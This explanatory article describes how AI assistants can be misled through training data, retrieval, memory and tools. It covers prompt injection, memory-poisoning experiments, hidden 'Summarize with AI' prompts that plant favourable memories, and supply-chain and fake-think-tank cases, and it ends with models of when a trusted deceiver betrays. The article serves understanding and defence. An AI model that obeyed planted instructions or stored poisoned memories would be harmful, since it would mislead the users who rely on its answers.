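# Long-horizon manipulation of AI knowledge sources and the exploitation of earned credibility

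## How AI systems take in outside information and decide what to trust

In long-horizon manipulation of AI knowledge sources, someone plants material on the web, or spends months or years building a good reputation there, and later uses that material or reputation to mislead an AI system and the people who rely on it. A knowledge source is anything outside the system that it learns from or consults, such as a website, dataset, encyclopedia, tool, or person.

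Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous quantity of it. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now ask these assistants questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and they get one answer instead of a list of pages to choose from, which makes the assistants worth manipulating. According to *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), propagandists who once used AI only to make propaganda now also target the AI itself.

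A hypothetical website publishes 2,000 shipping statistics a year, such as container volumes and port delays, and AI assistants often cite it. Its staff are honest, but typing errors and late revisions make 2% of the figures wrong, or 40 a year. Readers and rivals check 5% of the figures, or 100 a year. If they choose those 100 at random, they will find about two of the mistakes and miss about 38.

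Suppose the site reports that traffic at a certain port fell by a third last year, when it had risen. That false figure can end up in an AI answer in four main ways, which work at very different speeds.

### Four routes from a web page to an answer

The slowest route is training. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, and the model learns facts along with grammar. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples and feedback so that it behaves as an assistant. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, lists the training data for one recent model as public internet text, public and private datasets, some user data, and synthetic data generated by other models. The port figure could enter through any of these sources, including text generated by another model that had processed the shipping site.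 A single copy on one page may well have no effect on the model, although a few hundred documents can be enough to plant some behaviours.

A wrong figure in a model's training data can take months to reach its answers. Claude Fable 5 has a training data cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5*). A wrong figure from January 2026 could therefore have had no effect for about five months and then appeared in answers for a year or more. The gap was about four months for GPT-6 Astra, which has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*) and was introduced on 3 September (LLM Reference, *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, 2026). It was about three months for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September 2026 with a June cutoff (Anthropic, *Models overview*). A figure that appears just after the cutoff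 can't enter the training data until the next model. Outsiders can't always tell whether a page appeared before or after a model's cutoff, because declared cutoffs are hard to interpret. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tries to solve this problem by testing models' knowledge directly.

Once a model has learned a wrong figure, the figure is hard to remove. The model stores what it has learned across billions of numerical parameters, so the figure can't be deleted like a line of text. The developer can train the model further or supply the right figure along with the question, but the usual remedy is to replace the model, which can take more than a year. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* show that a version of Claude Opus 3 dated February 2024 stayed in service until January 2026, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. If the wrong figure is still online when the developer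 gathers data for the next model, that model may learn it too.

Retrieval is much faster. The system looks up documents when it answers a question and gives them to the model to read, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a fake article about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists on his own website. The site gets little traffic, he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. By the next day ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating his invented title, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Planting false information this way doesn't always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, but most of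 the other topics the researchers tried were not picked up. An invented concept probably has an advantage, since no other page contradicts it.

A retrieved falsehood lasts as long as the page stays online and the search system keeps finding it. The shipping site can correct its port figure, and new answers should reflect the correction once the search system picks it up. If the site's owner refuses, the search company can rank the page lower or remove it from results. Neither step corrects other sites that have copied the number.

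The third route is memory. Many assistants save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. A freight buyer's assistant might store "prefers to avoid this port" after reading the wrong statistic once. Companies already try to exploit this. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days examining AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 legitimate businesses, designed to make assistants remember a business favourably, often as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some earlier cases.

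The false memory has no effect until the user asks a relevant question, which may happen the same afternoon or weeks later. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could lead an assistant to store a false memory about the user, and whether the assistant would retrieve that memory in a later conversation and act on it. Storing the memory succeeded almost every time on some models and seldom on others. Once an assistant had retrieved the false memory, it usually did what the attacker wanted. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, treats an agent's work as a series of sessions that each start with the memory left by the previous one, so one bad entry can have cumulative effects. Most assistants let users review and delete their saved memories, but users must first suspect a problem, and few remember what they clicked on a month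 earlier.

The last route is through tools and other agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, and it often gets its information from a tool, such as a database or a company's data feed, or from another agent. If it draws on the shipping site's feed, it acts on the wrong figure immediately, perhaps by making a booking at a different port. Correcting the feed prevents new errors but doesn't cancel the booking. The figure may also remain in memory after the task ends, because agents routinely save what their tools return. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) studies attacks that enter through a tool and end up in memory.

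These differences matter to a deceiver with a particular date in mind, such as an election or the award of a contract. A deceiver who relies on retrieval can start late, but a victim who notices can sometimes get the page corrected or demoted within days. To influence training, the deceiver has to plant the material months ahead without knowing exactly when the developer will stop collecting data, but no one can withdraw the claim quickly once the model is in use.

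### False content and hidden instructions

So far the port figure could be an honest mistake. Poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful material where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it. The material can be a false statement or an instruction. Hiding an instruction in a document, in the hope that the model will obey it as though it came from the user, is called prompt injection.

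*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two sellers of airline tickets. One writes on its page that the agent should ignore all competitors, even cheaper ones. The other falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The first page contains an out-of-place command, which a filter can learn to spot. The second contains only information, worded just as an honest offer might be, so the agent can detect the lie only by looking for other evidence.

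Developers have made great progress against the first seller's method. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic. They succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and 1.0% of the time against the larger Opus 5.5. There is no reason to expect similar gains against the second seller's method, because it contains no instruction that a model could refuse.

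The two methods can also work together. In the memory attacks above, an instruction makes the agent save a false statement, which then looks like any other saved fact. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. It also found that storing and recalling memories freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison.

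### Where judgements of trust come in

So whether a model accepts a plain false statement depends a lot on who makes it. The source is judged at several points, some of them before the page reaches the model.

Developers make the first decisions about what to trust when they clean their training data. Anthropic names two methods, deduplication (removing repeated text) and classification (sorting text automatically so that developers can drop what they don't want). Both help remove junk, but a wrong number in a tidy table on a respectable shipping site would probably get through.

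Search ranking largely determines which sources an AI system uses in retrieval, since the model can only read what the search returns. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, although the company says it was already enforcing the same rules, eWeek reports. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites Cornell Tech research that found a single planted comment can change what an AI system recommends. This makes enforcement difficult, because demoting a whole site over one comment would be a blunt remedy. Bad sites also get through. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests with about 151 shopping brands, in which risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of the answers that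 showed such a site recommended it as a place to shop.

The operator of an AI service can avoid much of this by letting it read only a list of preferred sites, but this reduces coverage. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust a curated collection but will find nothing there for many questions, while the open web has something on almost everything but its quality is inconsistent. A list also concentrates risk in the sites it includes. If the shipping site is added, nobody may check it again for years.

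Some systems use ratings instead. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes how designers of retrieval systems first asked only whether a document was relevant, then began asking whether its source was credible too. Some of these systems give less weight to sources that were assigned low scores in advance. These scores are reputation signals, as are votes, badges and citation counts. A reputation signal is a summary used in place of a source's track record, which is the history of its past claims as far as others can check it.

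Finally, the model itself weighs the sources it reads. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each answer when neither table had a source, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. The models gave most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. But the preference could flip when the less credible source's claim appeared more than once. Because the sources were invented, they had no track record, and the models were judging them by their labels.

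Better information about the source helps a lot, at least when there is something bad to report. Schlichtkrull asked 19 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, whether to include misleading documents in a summary for a user, across 60 invented cases. Without added information about the source, they included 88.6% of the documents on average. A critical note about the source cut GPT-4.1's rate from 90% to 25%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 61.7% to 1.7%. For the shipping site, though, an honest background check would describe years of mostly accurate figures, and a model that took account of it would trust the next figure more.

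### What makes manipulation long-horizon

Two features define long-horizon manipulation. There is a delay between preparation and effect, and the deceiver uses trust that has accumulated in the meantime.

Delay and growing trust can each occur without the other. The dormant memories that Pulipaka and colleagues studied involve delay but no growth in trust, because nobody sees the entry in the meantime and so nobody comes to rely on it more. The same is true of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can also exploit existing trust without delay. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has come to treat a website as authoritative may extend that trust to the comments underneath its articles. Someone who posts a false comment there can take advantage within minutes of a reputation that the site took years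 to build.

When the two are combined, the deceiver's position improves with time. Schlichtkrull mentions a version from financial fraud, in which the fraudster builds a reputation for trustworthiness and then disappears with the money, and notes that fact-checking copes badly with it. The shipping site's owner could do something similar by publishing honest figures for three years and then one deliberately false figure in the week when a large port contract is up for decision. The turn is the moment when a source that has behaved well begins to deceive. At the turn, the owner exploits earned credibility, the trust that a source has gained through its own record of being accurate or useful. If readers choose which figures to check at random, there is a 5% chance that any of them will check the false one. Until that week, the only errors on the site would be its usual 40 mistakes a year.

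## Earned, borrowed, bought and manufactured credibility

The owner of the shipping site published honest figures for three years before adding a false one. Other deceivers work faster by using someone else's name, buying something that people already trust, or faking the outward signs of authority. Each method leaves different evidence, so it matters which one a hostile source has used.

### Four ways to gain trust

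A source with earned credibility has been accurate or useful, so an audit of its past finds nothing wrong. Someone could expose the shipping site's owner by checking the deliberately false figure, or by finding evidence outside the site's record, such as a message in which the owner discusses the plan.

Borrowed credibility belongs to someone else, whose name or appearance the deceiver uses without permission. A stranger could copy the shipping site's design at a slightly different web address and publish the false port figure there. Comparing the two addresses or emailing the real site's staff would expose the copy. Russian propagandists did this to the Israeli news site Walla in 2023. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) describes fake Walla pages at an address ending in .com.co instead of Walla's real .co.il. One page falsely reported that Israel's ambassador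 to Ukraine had insulted Ukrainian national heroes.

With bought credibility, the deceiver pays for a website or popular account that already has a good record, or for the help of a respected person. The record is genuine, but somebody else built it. A buyer can also buy a lapsed web address that a training dataset still points to. The purchase may show up in ownership filings, payment records or changes in who can publish, but it won't show up in the old articles.

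Manufactured credibility consists of fabricated signs of authority, such as invented experts, false partners, fake reviews or an official-looking index. An investigator exposes it by tracing each sign to its source and finding, for example, that a professor has never heard of the institute that lists them or that an article has a different author from the one claimed.

Real cases often combine several of these types of credibility. For example, a fake institute may borrow a famous professor's name. In such cases, it helps to ask what led people to trust the source, and whether they would have trusted it without that.

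### Trust earned by real work

The clearest case of earned credibility is the attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. An unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin was responsible for its code, and the attacker took over much of his role by being helpful. Like a reader of the shipping site, Collin had to judge a stranger by past work, though that work was code rather than factual claims.

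*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first patch, or proposed code change, from someone using the name Jia Tan to 29 October 2021. It was harmless, and the patches that followed look fine even in hindsight. In April 2022 a stranger calling himself Jigar Kumar began to complain that the maintainer, Collin, was ignoring Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in the next month. In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it and suggested handing the project over. By the end of June, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

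Tan could add code directly by the end of 2022 and published a release of the program for the first time in March 2023. Two days later, Tan arranged to receive the project's reports from Google's automated bug-finding service. On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Tan added a backdoor, code that would have let its creator run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in. Tan hid it in a folder of test files, where unreadable data was normal.

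The compromised versions reached test editions of two major Linux systems, Debian and Fedora. On 28 March, a developer named Andres Freund found the backdoor and warned Debian. He had been investigating why remote logins were using too much processing power, not auditing XZ Utils. In the title of his account, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont described it as an attack "that got caught by chance". An error-checking tool had flagged the code on 4 March, but Tan responded with a false explanation and a supposed fix, then quietly replaced the backdoor files. That explanation was presumably easier to accept from a maintainer with two years of good work than from a newcomer.

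Checking who had published the release would not have helped. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, told Duo that the attack came from "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish this".

Tan's credibility wasn't entirely earned. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure Collin. Some of Tan's own work also looks suspicious now. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes an account of a change Tan made to a different project in 2021, which replaced a function with a less secure version. Nobody noticed it at the time. Still, the complaints worked only because Collin had a capable helper available, and Tan had become that helper by doing useful work.

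Products, like people, can earn trust. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that a group it calls ShadyPanda had infected 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users through browser extensions. Five of the extensions began as legitimate programs, but an update in mid-2024 made them fetch and run new code every hour and send users' browsing histories to the attackers. Google had once featured and verified one of the five, Clean Master, in its store.

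The five extensions that turned malicious had about 300,000 installs, or 7% of the 4.3 million in the headlines, so the betrayal of trust was much smaller than the headlines suggest. Nearly all the other installs came from five other Edge extensions, which Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) describes as a separate spyware operation dating from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that all of the first five had run normally since 2018, while The Hacker News, a security news site, says that only three had operated legitimately for years. It adds that the attackers may have inflated the download counts, in which case some of the apparent popularity was manufactured.

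Google's badge was a genuine reputation signal, but it applied to an earlier version of Clean Master. The browser stores examined extensions when developers submitted them and then largely left them alone, an approach Koi summarized as "static analysis at submission, trust after approval, no ongoing monitoring". The new code also did nothing malicious while the browser's developer tools were open. A user who looked up Clean Master after the update would have found a long history and many other users, neither of which would have revealed the change.

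### A borrowed name and a two-day record

In September 2025 an email tool for AI assistants seemed to follow the same pattern. The tool, postmark-mcp, let an assistant send email through a company called Postmark. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Developers could download the tool from npm, a public library of software packages. According to the security firm Koi, 15 versions worked perfectly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email.

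The postmark-mcp package had a clean record for only two days. Its developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025) and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). That is too short to fit Koi's description of trust built up over time, or its warning that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns. Postmark also says that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", but a developer can publish that many in an afternoon.

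The developer hadn't written the working code in those clean versions either. Koi found that he had copied it from Postmark's official project and published it as his own package under the same name, which was free because Postmark had never put its tool on npm.

The developer had some credibility of his own. He used his real name, he maintained 31 other packages, and Koi describes his public profile as full of legitimate projects. A careful user who looked him up might have been reassured. But the package's credibility was mainly borrowed, because the obvious reason to install something called postmark-mcp is that it seems to come from Postmark. Anyone could have found out that it didn't by asking the company on the first day, before the package diverted any email. In the XZ case, asking Collin about Tan would not have exposed the attack, because Collin would have vouched for him.

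The damage is uncertain. Koi suggested that 300 organisations might be affected, assuming that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, but admitted this was guesswork. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been automated or repeat downloads by the same people.

A package that borrows a trusted name can do harm without even two days of good behaviour first. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that in June 2026 another package imitated the official MCP tool for the Postgres database and sent out information about the user's computer as soon as someone installed it.

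### A think tank made from other people's work

The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that were promoting it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a check of 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts. Thirty-four had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, but the website credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

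Much of the institute's list of experts turned out to be false when people checked it. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that at least three were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, learned of his supposed role from a journalist, according to Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) notes that two others, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded. The website also named the United Nations, UNICEF, UNESCO and the World Bank as partners, but all four denied this to The Insider, the Russian investigative outlet that published *Kremlin-linked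 Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026).

The institute's main product was a "sovereignty index" that ranked nearly 200 countries across seven areas, from politics to the military. The United States came first, then China and Switzerland, with Russia fourth. Šlerka notes that the index doesn't look like propaganda at first glance. The institute published its indicators and data sources, but its description of the method left out the experts' individual answers and the details of how the data became scores, so an outsider couldn't work out whether Russia deserved fourth place. Reports on the same website were less restrained, including one that accused France's leaders of selling the country off in parts.

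ChatGPT played a fairly small part. The operators used it to write social media posts and replies promoting the institute, while the articles and country reports came from elsewhere. The Insider later stated that OpenAI had traced the institute's published material to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's report says its models did not generate the articles.

In its defense, the institute told The Jerusalem Post that it published original research and kept an open-access library of important works by scholars of sovereignty. That could explain why articles from elsewhere were on the website, but it doesn't explain why a food scientist's name was on a paper about migration. After OpenAI's report, the website changed that credit to Kate Hooper, one of the real authors.

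The institute had almost no record of its own that deserved trust. Many of the articles it copied were probably sound, but the credit for that belongs to the people who wrote them. Its audience was also small. Most of its promotional posts got few views, although Telegram channels connected with the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. On a six-category scale of how far influence operations spread, OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of the third category, which covers campaigns that are on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

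Although the institute's signs of authority were mostly fake, some readers did trust them. Šlerka found that its index and several of its studies had appeared in reputable media and academic texts. On 14 September, about three weeks after OpenAI's report, International Business Times' *The Burke Index* (2026) presented the index as an attempt to measure how far a state can make and carry out its own decisions. Mentions like these give later readers a more respectable source to cite.

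Manufactured signs of credibility may work particularly well on AI systems, since the models that Schuster and colleagues tested judged invented sources by their labels. Some propagandists appear to be aware of this. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

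The Burke Institute took longer to set up. Šlerka obtained a December 2024 plan for a think tank in Israel from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow marketing firm that the United States and the European Union have sanctioned for its influence operations. Its writers complained that Russian narratives lacked a source that Western media would consider legitimate, and they proposed Israeli founders with degrees in political science. Someone registered the institute's web address less than two months later, and the institute became active in late summer 2025. The institute closely resembles the plan, but Šlerka found no proof that the agency ran it and no overlap between their technical systems. OpenAI could not establish how the operators in Russia were connected to the handful of people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences and elsewhere.

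The operation was patient, with about 20 months between the plan and OpenAI's report, but the institute spent that time building a façade. If it had instead done careful research under its researchers' own names, OpenAI's check of 36 articles would have found nothing wrong.

### Sales, threats and honest mistakes

An organisation can also pay for access to the trust that readers place in someone else. A Ukrainian summary of a joint investigation by three news outlets, ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, reports that a journalist who spread the Burke Institute's material first admitted taking cash for it and later tried to retract the admission. It also reports that the leaked plans budgeted about $80,000 for the project's first six months, plus around 3 million roubles a month for content, opinion leaders and accommodation.

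Credibility can also be bought outright. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought Polyfill, a service from which more than 100,000 websites loaded a small piece of code. By June, according to the security firm Sansec, that code was sending some visitors on mobile phones to a betting site. The websites' owners hadn't changed anything, and many had added the code years earlier, when someone else ran the service.

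Suppose the shipping site's honest owner retires and sells it to a propagandist, who keeps the staff and the design and publishes the false port figure a year later. This is exploitation, because the new owner knowingly uses readers' trust to mislead them. The credibility is bought, and the old owner has done nothing wrong unless he knew what the buyer intended. A company register might show the sale, but it might not if the buyer acquired a parent company or paid the old owner to remain as a figurehead. If the buyer keeps publishing accurate figures, there is no exploitation.

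An honest editor who gives in to a threat is harder to classify. If someone threatens the editor's family and the editor publishes the false figure, the editor is deceiving readers, so this is the turn by definition, even though the editor hates doing it. The person making the threats is the one exploiting the site's earned credibility. Ownership records won't help, because the same person is still in charge. An investigator would need evidence of the threat or would have to check the figure. Collin's situation was different because, although the strangers pressed him to share control of XZ Utils, he trusted Tan in good faith and never knowingly published anything harmful.

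An honest source can also become wrong by accident. Perhaps the port changes how it counts containers and the shipping site's staff don't notice, so their figures for that port are wrong for six months, including the week when the large contract is decided. From outside, this looks just like the planned deception, because a long accurate record is followed by a false figure at a crucial moment. But nobody has exploited anything, because nobody knew that the figure was false.

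How a source responds to a correction is some evidence of its honesty, but weaker evidence than it seems. An honest site will usually fix its mistake and explain how it happened, but a dishonest one can fix its mistake too, as the Burke Institute did with the migration article. Asking whether the source planned the deception from the beginning doesn't help much either. Koi speculated that the postmark-mcp developer might have run into money trouble or received a tempting offer. Even if he meant well at first, he was exploiting his users' trust from the moment he added the line that copied their mail.

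The most awkward case combines a sincere source with a deliberate lie. A port official who wants to influence the contract sends the shipping site a false figure, and the staff publish it, believing it's true. The official has borrowed, without their knowledge, the credibility they earned. Anyone who investigated the staff would find only honest people, and the false figure would come to light only if somebody checked it against a source other than the official.

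## When a patient deceiver uses up its credibility

A deceiver who has earned people's trust may be able to abuse it only once. The shipping site's owner could have published the false port figure in the first month, when few people would have relied on it, or waited until the week of the contract. Economists and political scientists have built models of this choice that help predict who will wait, for how long, and for what.

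### Why an enemy tells the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed a simple version of the problem. A receiver makes a series of decisions and depends on a sender for information. The sender may be a friend, who wants the receiver to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver doesn't know which, and promises don't help because an enemy would make them too. After each decision the receiver finds out whether the sender's report was true, and can judge the sender only by this record.

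An enemy who lies at the first opportunity gains once, and then the receiver stops listening. If the enemy tells the truth instead, it gives up that gain but makes the receiver readier to act on its later reports, including those about more important decisions. The enemy therefore tells the truth for as long as this future influence is worth more than a lie today. Lying can become the better choice when a decision is unusually important, or when the relationship is about to end and there is little future influence left to protect.

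Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through an example in which a board fills a post in each of five periods. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they don't, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they share its aims. If there were only one period, the board should choose the safe candidate, because the abler candidate's expected value is only a third.

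Over five periods, the board does better by appointing the abler candidate, even though that person may be a hidden opponent. An opponent in office earns 2 per period for serving the board and 3 for betraying it, and 1 per period once out of office. Salonen and Wiberg describe an equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody gains by departing from. In it, the opponent serves loyally for three periods, is equally likely to serve or betray the board in the fourth, and betrays it in the fifth if still in office. From the fourth period on, either choice has an expected total of 4. Betrayal brings 3 in the fourth period and 1 in the fifth, while loyalty brings 2 in the fourth and an even chance of 3 or 1 in the fifth.

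The board learns nothing from the first three periods, because a friend and an opponent behave identically in them. After three periods of perfect service, it should still think there is a one-in-three chance that the candidate is a friend.

British intelligence did something similar in the Second World War, when the security service, MI5, controlled a group of agents whom Germany believed to be its own spies. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard known to the British as Garbo, who invented more than 20 sub-agents and sent the Germans a mixture of harmless truths, falsehoods and important truths that arrived too late. In November 1942, for example, a letter accurately warning of the Allied landings in North Africa was postmarked before them but reached the Germans afterward.

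On 9 June 1944, three days after D-Day, Garbo reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to Garbo, since other deceptions also suggested Calais and the Germans already expected an attack there. But the timing fits Sobel's theory well, because the stakes were unlikely to get any higher and the agents would be worth much less once the Allies were established in France. The Germans didn't notice the betrayal, and awarded Garbo the Iron Cross that summer.

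### When to use it and when to wait

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, put double agents in the same category as cracked codes, spies and new weapons. Each can surprise an opponent, but using it risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), adapted the model to attackers who know of a weakness in someone's computer system. It applies to trusted sources with little change, and has these parts:

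- The stakes, s, are how much the deceiver gains, or the victim loses, if the victim believes a particular claim. The deceiver knows this year's stakes and how often each level comes up, but not when the next large occasion will arrive.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the deceiver will act. Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that a given year reaches it, and G(T) is the average gain in the years that do.
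- Stealth, S, is the probability that a means of deception can still be used after it has been used once.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it survives to the next year if the deceiver leaves it unused.
- The discount, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. A patient deceiver has a w close to 1.

Call the total value of the means of deception V. In a year when the deceiver acts, they gain G(T) on average and keep a future worth wSV. In a year when they wait, they gain nothing now and keep a future worth wPV. Weighting the two by how often they happen gives:

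V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

V appears on both sides. Collecting its terms on the left and dividing gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / ((1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S))

The numerator is the average gain per year while the means of deception lasts, and the denominator measures how fast its value falls. The first part of the denominator, 1 − wP, is the loss from impatience and decay even if the deceiver never acts. The second part is the extra loss from acting, which depends on how often the deceiver acts and how much each use reduces the chance that the means of deception survives.

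The deceiver should therefore act when today's stakes are at least w(P − S)V, the future value that acting puts at risk.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die. Each year's roll, from 1 to 6, sets the stakes. If w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, acting halves the chance of survival. A deceiver who acts on a roll of 3 or higher will act in four years out of six on average and gain an average of 4.5 each time, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so V is 5.77, the highest value for any threshold.

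Important events often matter far more than ordinary ones, so Axelrod and Iliev also suggest a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these numbers, the same equation raises the best threshold to the fourth face, worth 8, and gives a value of about 20.3.

| Lowest face on which the deceiver acts | Value with stakes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Value with stakes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|
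| First | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| Second | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| Third | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| Fourth | 5.43 | 20.3 |
| Fifth | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| Sixth | 2.94 | 15.7 |

A deceiver who gets the threshold slightly wrong loses little, because thresholds near the best one have almost the same value. The model is therefore better at predicting the direction of each factor's effect than the exact moment of a betrayal.

Large stakes in rare events favour waiting, as the second die shows. High persistence does too, because the opportunity will probably still be there later. When Axelrod and Iliev set persistence at 0.1 and stealth at half that, the best policy with the ordinary die was to act on any roll. With persistence at 1 and stealth still half of persistence, it was to wait for a 4. Low stealth also favours waiting, because a deceiver who will probably get only one use should save it for a good occasion. If stealth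 is as high as persistence, acting is no more likely than waiting to end the opportunity, so the deceiver should act every time. The deceiver should also act every time if the stakes never change, as for a thief selling stolen credit card numbers.

The stakes could vary much more for the shipping site than for the die. Suppose a false port figure is worth 1 to the owner in an ordinary year, but 100 in the one year in 20 when a large contract is up for decision. With persistence at 0.95, stealth at 0.1 and the same discount, lying every year is worth about 6.5 to the owner, and waiting for the contract is worth about 27. But about half of the owners who chose to wait would lose the site before the contract came up, perhaps to bankruptcy or a better competitor. Those owners would never publish a deliberate falsehood, and nobody would have reason to suspect them.

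Waiting is also more attractive with credibility than with a software weakness, because credibility can grow. A weakness can only remain or disappear, but a site that keeps publishing accurate figures may gain readers, and AI assistants may cite it more often. A lie next year could then do more damage than the same lie today. Jia Tan's 28 months on XZ Utils seem to fit this pattern better than the die example, because Tan spent much of that time gaining authority over the program rather than waiting for an important date.

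### Small lies that pass as mistakes

In Sobel's model, a false report gives the enemy away because a friend would never make one, but real sources also make honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to insiders whose announcements can move share prices. Because their knowledge is imperfect, even honest insiders are sometimes wrong. The public can therefore never be certain that a false announcement was a lie, so a dishonest insider can manipulate prices repeatedly.

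Suppose a dishonest owner of the shipping site adds 20 deliberate errors a year to its usual 40 accidental ones, so that 3% of the figures are false instead of 2%. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner is doing this checks a figure and finds it false. Because honest sites also make mistakes, this should raise the reader's estimate only to about 14%, rather than to certainty. Finding about 40 correct figures would bring it back to 10%.

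In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, honest error raises stealth, and higher stealth favours frequent lies at low stakes. This can be consistent with a deceiver waiting years for one large betrayal, because stealth probably depends on the size of the lie. Few people will investigate a wrong figure for a minor port. If a wrong figure decides a large contract, the losing bidder has a strong reason to investigate, and "it was a typing error" will be a less convincing excuse. Axelrod and Iliev use a single value for stealth on all occasions. If stealth were lower for larger lies, the same owner might tell small lies regularly and save a large one, although every small lie would put the large one at some risk.

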